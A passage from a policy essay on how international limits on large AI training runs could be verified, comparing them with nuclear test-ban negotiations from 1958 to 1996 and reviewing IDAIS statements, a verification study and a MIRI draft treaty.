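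This inequality sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, above which the monitoring state has learned so much that it would do better to break the deal and use the information. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. Cryptographers and hardware engineers can raise the maximum by building tools that reveal less. Negotiators can lower the minimum by choosing a limit that is less rewarding to break. Capping a state at a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than banning them, for example, because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

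A state may resist inspections even when it is not hiding a violation. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but never agreed limits on armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and security offices even though it had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow him, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A state that closes part of a data centre may likewise have an innocent reason, and negotiators should decide in advance how it can prove this.

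In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies have the worst trade-off. They classify 24 military technologies by whether outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology (integration).

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
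| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". AI chips clearly belong in the right-hand column, since the same cluster can serve customers, scientists and spies. The row depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on military AI would be in the dead zone, because a chip looks the same whatever its owner uses it for. A rule about the size of training runs doesn't depend on their purpose, and a run on 32,000 chips is hard to mistake for ordinary office computing. If better training methods force the states to lower the threshold, the runs it covers will become harder to distinguish from ordinary computing, and the agreement will move towards the dead zone.

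### How much doubt is acceptable

Mayhew and colleagues call adequate verification "sufficient confidence", and they also treat it as a political standard. Governments negotiate how large a violation must be to matter and how likely its detection must be, and the treaty reflects the result. The standard also changes over time. Failing to detect 10 per cent of a rival's warheads is much more serious when the rival is allowed only 100 than when it is allowed 4,000, and after complete disarmament even one or two hidden warheads could matter.

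By this reasoning, the running example is a sensible first agreement. Both states keep training models, so an undetected run means an unpleasant surprise. If they had promised to stop training large models, a single undetected run might give one of them a lasting lead, so each would want far more intrusive monitoring.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied how domestic politics shaped these standards in nuclear verification. As Daley summarises her work, measurements narrow the range of reasonable opinions but don't settle which one is right, and politicians exploit the remaining uncertainty. For example, opponents of a complete nuclear test ban stressed the assumptions under which an explosion would be easiest to hide. Something similar would happen with AI, where anybody who disliked an agreement could describe a new way to hide a training run and insist that inspectors be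 able to catch it.

Coe and Vaynman think this explanation puts too much weight on domestic politics. In their view, hawks are hard to satisfy only because the access that would satisfy them is usually too dangerous to grant. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better privacy tools should eventually reduce the opposition, whereas Gallagher's account implies that opponents will raise their demands. The INF talks fit both accounts, because the new sensor reduced the danger and Soviet leaders also had to overrule their own military. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues in her 2026 book that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible.

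### Do these problems make each other worse?

In Daley's view, the difficulties described so far form a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic critics in the other state point to that doubt and demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds this up, so better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that can find a hidden training run in a stream of harmless-looking data can find other secrets there too, and the state under inspection also has to worry about what its rival will be able to infer from the same data in ten years.

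To slow the loop, he proposes what he calls filterability, which means the inspected state should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before an agreement is close, with agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent replication. Opponents would then find it harder to produce a new technical scare whenever negotiators neared a deal. He admits that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile state.

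The argument is plausible, but it depends on how far better software lowers both the number of readings monitors need and the number the host will tolerate. Suppose monitors need 50 readings a day to detect a large run, and the host will tolerate 80. If better software cuts the monitors' need to 20, and the host fears the same software and will now tolerate only 30, the deal survives. It would fail if the host's tolerance fell to 10. Nobody has measured this for AI. Gargiulo and Kulp's success with far fewer power measurements suggests that the number of readings needed can drop a long way, but there is no equivalent figure for how much a rival could learn from years of the remaining readings.

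The nuclear record is mixed. Iraq and the first round of INF talks look much like the loop. But in the second round the Americans asked for less access, Moscow became less afraid, and the two sides agreed. Coe and Vaynman also compare the failed 1964 talks on freezing missile numbers with the successful SALT I talks of 1969 to 1972. They attribute the difference to improved satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. Better monitoring helped there because it made access unnecessary. AI analysis of satellite images and electricity supplies might do the same for undeclared data centres. The loop is probably a greater danger inside declared sites, where monitors depend on data that the host must hand over.

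### What happens after an accusation

The INF Treaty included a joint commission to discuss compliance, but the commission failed to resolve each side's accusations that the other had violated the treaty, which collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the two governments for not making full use of the commission. They advise states to raise concerns early and in confidence, because states tend to become fixed in their positions after a public accusation.

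Sceptics of arms control draw nearly the opposite lesson. NIPP (2026), an American think tank's occasional paper, criticises Washington for typically avoiding action on violations in order to protect the process. Both warnings are reasonable, because a confidential commission that lets an honest state explain an odd reading also gives a cheating state more time to complete its violation.

With AI, time is the main problem. Suppose monitors become suspicious on day 30 of a 90-day training run. If the accused state has three days to reply, inspectors then get access within seven, and the commission has 14 more to decide, it may not reach a conclusion until day 54, when the run is 60 per cent complete. Without deadlines, training would probably end before the commission had even met. The commission would also need a narrow agenda. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can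 Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts at talks turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues.

The academic theory is little help here because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors sometimes miss violations but never raise false alarms. Real monitors do raise false alarms, as the power-meter experiments showed, and most of a commission's work would be deciding which alarms were real.

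### A draft

A negotiator might expand the running case into something like this. The numbers are invented.

1. A "large run" is all work on one model, by any number of operators, that uses more than 2.9 million chip-days within 12 months. An annex gives the value of each type of chip.
2. Each state declares a large run 30 days before it begins, giving the site, the operator, the number of chips and the expected length.
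3. Each state keeps a register of its AI chips from manufacture or import until destruction, and reports the total at each site every three months.
4. Neither state disguises data centres or interferes with the other's satellites.
5. At declared sites, inspectors may use only the power meters and cable taps listed in an annex. The host may close rooms used for other work if it accounts for the chips inside by an agreed method.
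6. The host may examine all instruments beforehand and receives a copy of everything the inspectors take away.
7. Each state may demand six visits a year to undeclared sites. The host admits inspectors within seven days.
8. A joint commission considers complaints in confidence and reports within 14 days. If it cannot agree, the complaining state may suspend its own declarations.
9. The two states review the threshold and the annexes every year.

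An engineer would have to write most of the annexes and could improve the first and fifth points, but the other points involve little engineering. However, most of these provisions have close parallels in published treaties, so an AI scientist could have listed them after a week of reading. Experienced negotiators and inspectors add knowledge of how such provisions go wrong, which is harder to find in a treaty text.

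The draft does not state a probability of detection, but the number of visits implies one. If intelligence agencies have a list of 60 suspicious buildings and one hides an illegal cluster, inspectors who visit six at random have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If the agencies shorten the list to 12, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections was also about a number of visits that implied a chance of detection. A government that wants a higher chance can ask for more visits or spend more on intelligence, but more visits also mean more foreigners in its own data centres.

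None of this would persuade an unwilling government. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts openness to a deal, at least in principle, ahead of any question of enforcement. Zelikow and colleagues observe that past agreements depended on some understanding of what each side needed strategically, and that Washington and Moscow took 18 years to reach their first agreement, which came after the worst of their confrontation had passed. These are good reasons not to expect an AI treaty soon, but scientists have less reason to put off discussing the terms, since unofficial talks are one of the few places where rivals can come to understand each other's strategic needs.

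### Negotiators can be vague too

The Vienna Center tried out this kind of bargaining before writing its report, in a three-day workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers from countries with and without nuclear weapons. The workshop included a simulated negotiation on verifying nuclear warheads. One group combined initial declarations, inspections and electronic tracking, with extra inspections if the records did not match. Participants argued about whether the first declaration should cover all warheads or only those under treaty limits. The IDAIS statements do not address questions of this kind.

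But they tended to favour agreeing on a general framework first and adding detail later, because a narrow agreement is worth more than a comprehensive one that states won't accept. So even people who might one day negotiate such terms produced only an outline in three days, about the length of an IDAIS meeting. It was a training exercise, and experienced negotiators might have gone further.

The report's advice on negotiating is mostly practical. It recommends finding out early what each side will refuse to reveal, explaining technical systems in plain language with analogies, using precise terms, and keeping accurate records. It illustrates the risk of misunderstanding with the button Hillary Clinton gave the Russian foreign minister in 2009. The Russian word on it was supposed to mean "reset" but meant "overload".

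Mayhew and colleagues also recommend constructive ambiguity, in which negotiators deliberately choose wording that each side can interpret in its own way. They consider it risky and best suited to side issues, since the disagreement may return. Negotiators have sometimes been vague about verification itself. The 2002 US-Russian treaty on reducing strategic warheads contained no explicit verification provisions, and the parties relied on the measures already in START I. The AI scientists who called for "verifiable" red lines had no earlier agreement to rely on.

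## Did specialists make nuclear talks between scientists more precise?

Between 1958 and 1996, scientists and officials repeatedly tried to work out how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The mix of physicists, seismologists and diplomats varied, which makes these talks the best historical test of whether specialists matter. The politics changed along with the participants, so their effects are hard to separate. But the records are detailed, and later research shows which technical claims were right.

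Most of the arguments concerned underground tests. A deep explosion leaves no radioactive debris in the air, and its seismic waves can resemble an earthquake's. In 1958 Western experts trusted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every seismic station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. Background noise often hides this first movement.

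### Seven weeks in Geneva

In July 1958, experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to study how to detect violations of a test ban. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes this Conference of Experts as the first time governments had given a group of scientists a negotiating task of their own.

Among the full members of the two teams, the only diplomat was Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior Soviet foreign ministry official who said nothing in the formal sessions but clearly had a large say in the Eastern position. The three American members were physicists. The State Department sent three junior officials as advisers, including its 33-year-old officer in charge of disarmament affairs. Both teams could draw on seismologists. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Americans to treat their task as purely technical and did not expect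 them to need political guidance.

The experts had to decide how many monitoring stations, or control posts, a ban would need, and they considered three designs. The table gives the strength of explosions in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

| Design | Control posts | Performance on underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | No stated target. By a Western estimate, it would identify 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
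| American | About 650 | Identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| British | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Recognise 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion |

Detecting explosions as small as one kiloton, instead of five, required a monitoring network roughly four times as large. Readers could not have learned this from a statement calling for "an effective control system".

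The two sides agreed on a network close to the British design. Their report specified the instruments for each post, a staff of about 30, and a spacing of about 1,000 kilometres in earthquake zones. They estimated that 20 to 100 events a year, each at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, would remain unexplained. None of the AI scientists' statements includes a comparable estimate of how often monitoring would fail.

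The talks also changed some minds about Soviet intentions. Scoville, who advised the Western team, recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that many Americans arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a system it could evade. But Soviet scientists pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests, and accepted more control posts than they thought necessary. Every Western representative Scoville discussed this with had dropped the suspicion by the end.

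The experts were much less exact about inspections. They wrote only that the control organisation "can send an inspection group" to the site of a suspicious event. The Western scientists wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviets wanted a decision in each case, with a veto for each member. The report did not settle this disagreement. When the Soviet chairman, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, proposed how many foreigners should work at each post, the Western scientists refused to discuss the number because it was a political question.

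The experts could not avoid politics entirely, because somebody had to decide how large an undetected explosion was tolerable. According to Jacobson and Stein, the American chairman, James Fisk, tried desperately to find out whether Washington could accept the risk in the British design. He got no answer, and the experts agreed on the design anyway. Its 170 to 180 posts remained the basis for negotiations for three years. A senior American diplomat in the room might have forced Washington to decide, or at least warned the physicists that they were making Washington's decision.

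### New data and the "big hole"

The Geneva experts had based their estimates for underground tests on a single explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more. By January 1959 American officials had told the Soviets that the agreed network could identify 90 per cent of events only down to about 20 kilotons, rather than 5.

Carl Romney, an air force seismologist who had advised the Western team, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. He estimated that 100 to 500 of them would occur in the Soviet Union and China. Because the 1958 report contained numbers, its critics could use measurements from the Nevada tests to show exactly how far off it apparently was, which they could not have done with a vaguer report.

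Romney's numbers were much less accurate than the ones he was correcting. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that by the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure for the Soviet Union and China was close to zero. Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but a modern count gives 7,500. Seismologists had also found a better way to recognise explosions, though too late to help the negotiators of 1958–63. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the deep Earth, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large.

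More specialists did not produce agreement in the meantime. In November 1959 the governments sent a second group of experts to Geneva, including prominent seismologists from both countries. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the transcripts to reconstruct what happened. The two sides argued over whether the American seismographs were good enough, which magnitude scale to use, and whether to discard readings from stations at intermediate distances, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. They fitted different formulas to the same explosions, where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

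American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The Americans therefore put a 1-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.65, and the Soviets put it at 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this difference greatly affected estimates of how many earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as such an explosion. The Americans calculated 25,000, and the Soviets eventually reduced their own estimate to 3,000.

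Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. He saw no evidence that either side was arguing in bad faith. The data were uncertain enough to support both readings. The conference ended without a joint conclusion, and American policymakers came to doubt that scientists could stay out of politics in such a setting.

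Still, the specialists had expressed the dispute as two formulas that further explosions could test. One later formula for the Nevada test site gives magnitude 3.92 for a 1-kiloton explosion, almost exactly halfway between the values from the two earlier formulas. The comparison is rough because the sides had not agreed on a magnitude scale, but it suggests both had been wrong by about the same amount.

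Participants at the same meeting heard a theory that Hans Bethe, one of the physicists there, later called "the big hole". Scientists at the RAND Corporation had calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker than usual, an effect called cavity decoupling. If they were right, a 300-kiloton test could look like a 1-kiloton one. Bethe strongly supported a test ban and had presented a paper at the 1958 conference arguing that decoupling would not work. In 1959 he nevertheless helped to present the case that decoupling could work, alongside Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who opposed a ban.

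The Soviets were outraged and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to break it. An engineer would answer that nobody should trust a monitoring system until someone has tried to defeat it. But identifying the attack was far easier than determining whether anyone could carry it out. In 1959, an American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely than a 300-fold one. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the basic idea but suggested a factor below 300.

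The hole was also hard to dig. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun the cavity, even though they were not trying to keep it secret. But in March 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200, and opponents of a ban had an argument that its supporters could not yet refute.

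### A threshold of 4.75

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, an unusually exact threshold for an arms control proposal, and nearly all tests elsewhere. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold a month later but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests.

American officials believed that 4.75 corresponded to about 19 kilotons, because the formula then in use was

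M = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

But the relationship between magnitude and yield depends on the rock. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for typical explosions at each country's main underground test site. In Nevada, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons. At the site the Soviets later developed in Kazakhstan, it corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons. A limit at that magnitude would have looked equal, but the Soviet Union would have had to keep its tests to about a quarter the size of American ones.

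A seismologist could not have prevented this in early 1960, because nobody had yet measured a nuclear explosion under Kazakhstan. A negotiator might have arranged to review the number as measurements came in. A limit on training compute could be similarly lopsided if one state's better training methods let it build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

The two sides never signed the threshold agreement. The Soviet Union ended its moratorium on testing in September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later, and the Geneva conference closed in January 1962.

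### The sealed stations

The next proposal came from an unofficial meeting, the tenth Pugwash conference, held in London in September 1962. Three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement there suggesting sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". The stations would not need foreign staff, and the host country would be unable to tamper with the recordings. The scientists wrote that with data from the stations, an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections".

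The Soviet signatories included Yuri Riznichenko, a seismologist who had argued with the Americans in 1959, and Igor Tamm, a physicist who had been at the 1958 conference. President Kennedy later pointed out that none of the three American signatories was a seismologist. The signatories from both sides described a device clearly enough for officials to act on, but they gave no number of stations or inspections.

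Governments took up the idea quickly. On 3 December the Soviet Union proposed automatic stations in the official talks, and a week later it named three sites on its territory. The Americans considered only one of these suitable and proposed ten areas inside the Soviet Union, though they eventually said that seven stations might be enough. Moscow would accept no more than three, but by the end of January the two sides had agreed on three sites in each country. The British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that sealed instruments might reduce the number of unexplained events but would not "dispose of the need for verification" (Hansard, 1962).

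The Pugwash statement succeeded in getting its subject onto the official agenda without including any numbers, but the words "very few" caused more trouble.

### Three inspections or seven

Some American scientists at Pugwash had said privately that the West would be satisfied with very few inspections. In October 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, met Fedorov, whom he knew from earlier Pugwash meetings. By Wiesner's account, he said that if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections, Washington could reduce its demand from 12. By the Soviet account, Wiesner asked for two or three. The American negotiator Arthur Dean also mentioned eight to ten inspections to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, but Moscow recorded an offer of two to four.

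Khrushchev later said that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections because he believed this would secure a treaty. When the Americans insisted on eight to ten, he felt betrayed and thought he could not ask his colleagues to accept more. American officials denied the Soviet version of Dean's talks but never denied the account of Wiesner's. Some conceded that Moscow might have honestly misunderstood. Putting the number in writing might have prevented this serious misunderstanding.

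In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven on-site inspections a year. Newer seismic data had made this easier. Earlier American estimates of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. The newer data cut the estimated number above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 to 40 a year, and the Americans now expected only 10 to 15 unexplained events of that size annually.

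Suppose there were 12 suspicious seismic events in a year, and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would visit the right place 25 per cent of the time with three inspections and 58 per cent with seven. The Americans hoped to do better by using their own intelligence to choose sites. But going to the right place might not be enough. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had exploded needed more than two months to find radioactive material. The chief American negotiator, William Foster, added that a state would have to save one or two inspections for the end of the year to keep deterring its rival. With a quota of three, that left only one or two for the rest of the year.

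None of this made seven the right number of inspections. Wiesner thought five would be adequate, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would reportedly have settled for six. Daley is therefore right to call the figures political judgements. Domestic opposition also influenced each figure. Senator Hubert Humphrey, for example, was telling other delegations that the US Senate would not ratify a treaty with only three inspections.

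The two sides also disagreed about more than the number of inspections. The Americans proposed that each inspection cover at most 500 square kilometres, be requested within 60 days and normally be completed within six weeks. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss such details until the West accepted their quota. They regarded the details as a way to delay a treaty, while many American officials thought an agreed number would be worthless without them. Specialists had made the American offer precise, but this did not help with negotiators who wanted to settle the quota first.

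The treaty that followed in the summer of 1963 relied on hardly any of this work. Negotiators in Moscow agreed in ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea, without mentioning verification. Frank Press, the only seismologist on the American team, tried to meet his Soviet counterparts but was told that they were all away or otherwise unavailable. According to Jacobson and Stein, American officials already knew that they could not enforce the ban on tests in Soviet lakes. They included it anyway because the United States did not want to test in its own lakes, such as Lake Michigan.

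The Cuban missile crisis had made both leaders more willing to compromise, and both sides had less to gain from further tests above ground. Any influence seismology had was negative, because doubts about it helped to keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Richards and Zavales judge that by the end of the 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963. A complete ban took until 1996, so for most of that time a lack of technical knowledge was not the obstacle.

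### Instruments before treaties

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. The physicists Thomas Cochran and Evgeny Velikhov led the project, and American university seismologists brought the equipment. By July they were recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The US government was not a party to the agreement.

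This unofficial project was more exact than any joint statement could be, because it consisted of particular instruments in particular places. Its results were narrower than the publicity suggested. Moscow had suspended nuclear testing when the work began, and after resuming tests in February 1987 it made the Americans switch off their instruments during them. The Americans could still measure how quiet the local rock was and how well it carried seismic waves, which anyone designing a monitoring network would need to know. They had also obtained access that diplomats had been arguing about since 1958. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to demonstrate openness, and the same seismologists would probably have been refused ten years earlier.

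Two years later the governments ran their own Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. It helped them agree on verification rules for an older treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons.

The longest collaboration was the Group of Scientific Experts, which a disarmament committee in Geneva set up in 1976. Governments nominated its members, many of them seismologists. The members were to design and test a worldwide exchange of seismic data, but governments would decide whether it was good enough for a treaty. Console's *The GSE Story* traces the work through three reports and successive international trials. In the first trial, in 1984, stations exchanged basic measurements such as the arrival times of waves. In 1991 they exchanged the recordings themselves, and from 1995 the group tested a prototype of a permanent system.

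The group could therefore find faults before any country's security depended on the network. It also benefited from decades of improvements in instruments. A design for the 1995 trial had about 20 clusters of seismometers and 30 single stations, far fewer than the 1958 plan. Its designers still expected it to detect much weaker events than the experts of 1960 had thought the larger network could.

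Official negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, by coincidence about the number the experts had chosen in 1958. Those experts had left open how inspections would be approved, and the negotiators settled this by requiring the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. An inspection is therefore not automatic, but no single state can veto it. The treaty has never entered into force because several of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

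Daley seems right to take the group's work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. Keeping testing separate from judgement probably helped the group last. The 1958 experts mixed the two and ended up choosing a level of risk on behalf of governments that had not considered it.

### How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

Time and government instructions, as well as specialists, may explain why the Geneva experts wrote a more exact report than the AI scientists have. The experts had seven weeks, about 30 formal sessions and instructions from their governments to study a control system, while IDAIS participants had a few days and no mandate.

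Nuclear tests were easier to detect from abroad than AI training runs are. An explosion sends seismic waves across borders, so other countries can record it without permission, and a station in Alaska recorded the small Rainier explosion from 3,700 kilometres away. A training run sends out no such signal. A threshold based on explosive yield also goes out of date much more slowly than one based on compute, because a 5-kiloton explosion in a given kind of rock produced about the same waves in 1996 as in 1958.

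Before 1960, American spending on basic research in seismology was only about $0.7 million a year. After the disputes of 1959, the government increased its support more than thirtyfold, by Barth's estimate, and equipped about 125 stations around the world with standard instruments. That programme produced much of what negotiators later took for granted. If AI scientists want verification methods by a certain date, the size of the research budget may matter as much as who attends their meetings.

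The work was slow. The complete ban on nuclear tests came 38 years after the first conference, and the Group of Scientific Experts alone took 20 years. Daley thinks a similar effort for AI would need short, repeated rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises, and could not rely on the arms control institutions that supported the seismologists.

The closest precedents for unofficial AI dialogues are the Pugwash statement of 1962 and the seismic stations of 1986. The Pugwash statement, which had one seismologist among its six signatories, put an idea before governments within three months, but governments still disagreed over the numbers. Seismologists did the fieldwork for the 1986 stations, which produced measurements instead of a statement. Two cases cannot show that the difference in expertise caused the difference in results, especially since the 1986 group also had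 money, equipment and a host government that wanted it to succeed.

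## Does missing expertise explain the vague language?

If the AI scientists' statements are vague because too few specialists helped write them, texts written with specialists should answer more of the eight questions about verification than similar texts written without them. The texts have to be similar because a draft treaty will answer more questions than a one-page appeal, whoever writes them.

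At least six other explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Too few specialists | Texts written with specialists answer more questions than similar texts written without them |
| Consensus drafting | Detail disappears when everyone must agree to every sentence, even if specialists are present |
| Purpose and length | The same people write generally in an appeal and in detail in a design |
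| Political limits | Participants avoid anything that would embarrass or commit Beijing or Washington, such as inspections |
| Immature technology | Writers leave questions about tools open but can answer questions about deadlines and disputes |
| Avoiding bargaining | Writers leave out numbers that would favour one country |
| Two meanings of "verification" | Writers go into detail about testing models but not about checking on states |

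Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, an organiser who wants to avoid bargaining will probably also want a short statement that everybody can sign.

### Two people and two texts

The closest thing to a controlled experiment came in July 2025, when Robert Trager and Isabella Duan signed the statement from the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai and, with 25 other people, published *Verification for International AI Governance*, which is more than 160 pages long. IDAIS's summary of the statement has one sentence on verification between states, about red lines and an international body to coordinate standards.

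In the longer text, Harack and colleagues describe two ways to check that a data centre is following agreed rules. One uses security features that some AI chips already have, and the other uses new devices in the data centre's network. Either way, the equipment produces a cryptographic commitment to the code and data the chips used, and software in a neutral data centre later checks the real code and data against the rules.

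They also make assumptions that favour a state that wants to cheat. They suppose it can spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing power required. They expect new verification features on chips to take several years to become widespread, but think engineers might build and install the network devices within months.

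Trager and Duan presumably knew all this when they signed the Shanghai statement, so a lack of expertise among the signatories probably doesn't explain the missing detail. They were only two of the 32 and may not have written any of the text, but the organisers employ Duan and could have asked for a paragraph on verification.

According to Tsinghua IIIS, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting in April 2026. Trager directs the initiative, which had published the long study nine months earlier. Yet the signatories in London also left out checks between states. They were writing about criminals and terrorists, so the omission probably reflects the purpose of the meeting more than what the participants knew.

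The size of the group doesn't explain the difference either. The long study has 27 authors, and the Venice statement had 31 signatories. But Harack and colleagues did not all have to agree, and they note at the start that authorship "does not imply agreement with every claim". None of them listed an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so they also didn't have to reach consensus with researchers at Chinese institutions, which is the hardest kind to reach.

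Specialists contributed to the study, but they do not seem to have led it. Yanliang Pan works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Vincent Boulanin at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Ahmad Atamli of the University of Southampton researches trusted hardware. The study lists its authors in approximate order of contribution, and these three are 8th, 21st and 26th. Their affiliations suggest they are researchers, not career negotiators or inspectors. People who study AI governance apparently did most of the work.

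Harack and colleagues cite the Venice statement as a sign that AI needs verification. If such a statement is meant to draw researchers' attention to a problem, it can succeed without answering any of the eight questions.

### A draft treaty by four people

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), four of them drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

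Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the running case. States must report runs above 10^22 operations, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips has to be at a declared site. Each state registers its clusters within 120 days and updates the register every 90 days. It must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern raised by another state and five days to respond. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten and AI changes faster.

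They even specify how to count operations. Their rule uses the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't avoid the limit by switching to a different number format.

Three of the four lack the background one would expect. According to their profiles on MIRI's website, Aaron Scher earned a degree in psychology before moving into AI safety, David Abecassis was the lead designer of the video game *Teamfight Tactics*, and Peter Barnett studied physics. If they had written the draft alone, it would be good evidence that purpose matters more than credentials.

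But the fourth, Brian Abeyta, is a specialist. His MIRI profile lists two decades of work on nonproliferation and related risks, including at the State Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration. He began his career helping to secure nuclear sites in the former Soviet Union. The draft therefore fits both explanations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI paper, is more informative. It proposed rerunning declared work in a trusted data centre. Scher wrote it with Lisa Thiergart, who trained in computer science and machine learning. They may have had advice from specialists, but neither has a background in arms control. People without that background can evidently write about verification in detail when it is their subject.

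Abeyta may have contributed much of the draft's discussion of precedents, which accompanies nearly every article. Despite his experience, the draft has some serious gaps. It allows inspection of a suspected site only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously, and the council's first two members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. Soviet negotiators wanted this kind of veto in 1958, and the negotiators of the 1996 test ban treaty avoided it. Scher and colleagues may have included the veto deliberately, because they wanted the rules to reflect the power of the two countries.

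The draft also leaves a gap on small clusters, because it does not set a required probability of detection. The drafters expect intelligence agencies to find a cluster of 10,000 H100s fairly easily, but are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They calculate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days, so a cluster that agencies might well miss could break the ban in that time.

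The rules on secrets are also hard to reconcile. Inspectors are not allowed to take data out of a training facility, but the treaty's technical body must give the US and Chinese governments all the information it receives. It is unclear how these rules apply to a company's training code, which the technical body is entitled to examine. The draft is much more specific than any of the dialogues' statements, but it is not ready to sign. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers best guesses and leave much of the detail to annexes.

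### What specialists write on their own

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days applying data on past treaties to AI. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden provided the data. The mix of expertise was almost the reverse of that at an IDAIS meeting, since many participants knew about arms control and probably few built AI systems.

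*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47 per cent of the time. The IDAIS signatories have repeatedly proposed an international body, which suits a treaty with many members. If only the United States and China signed, the record suggests they would inspect each other.

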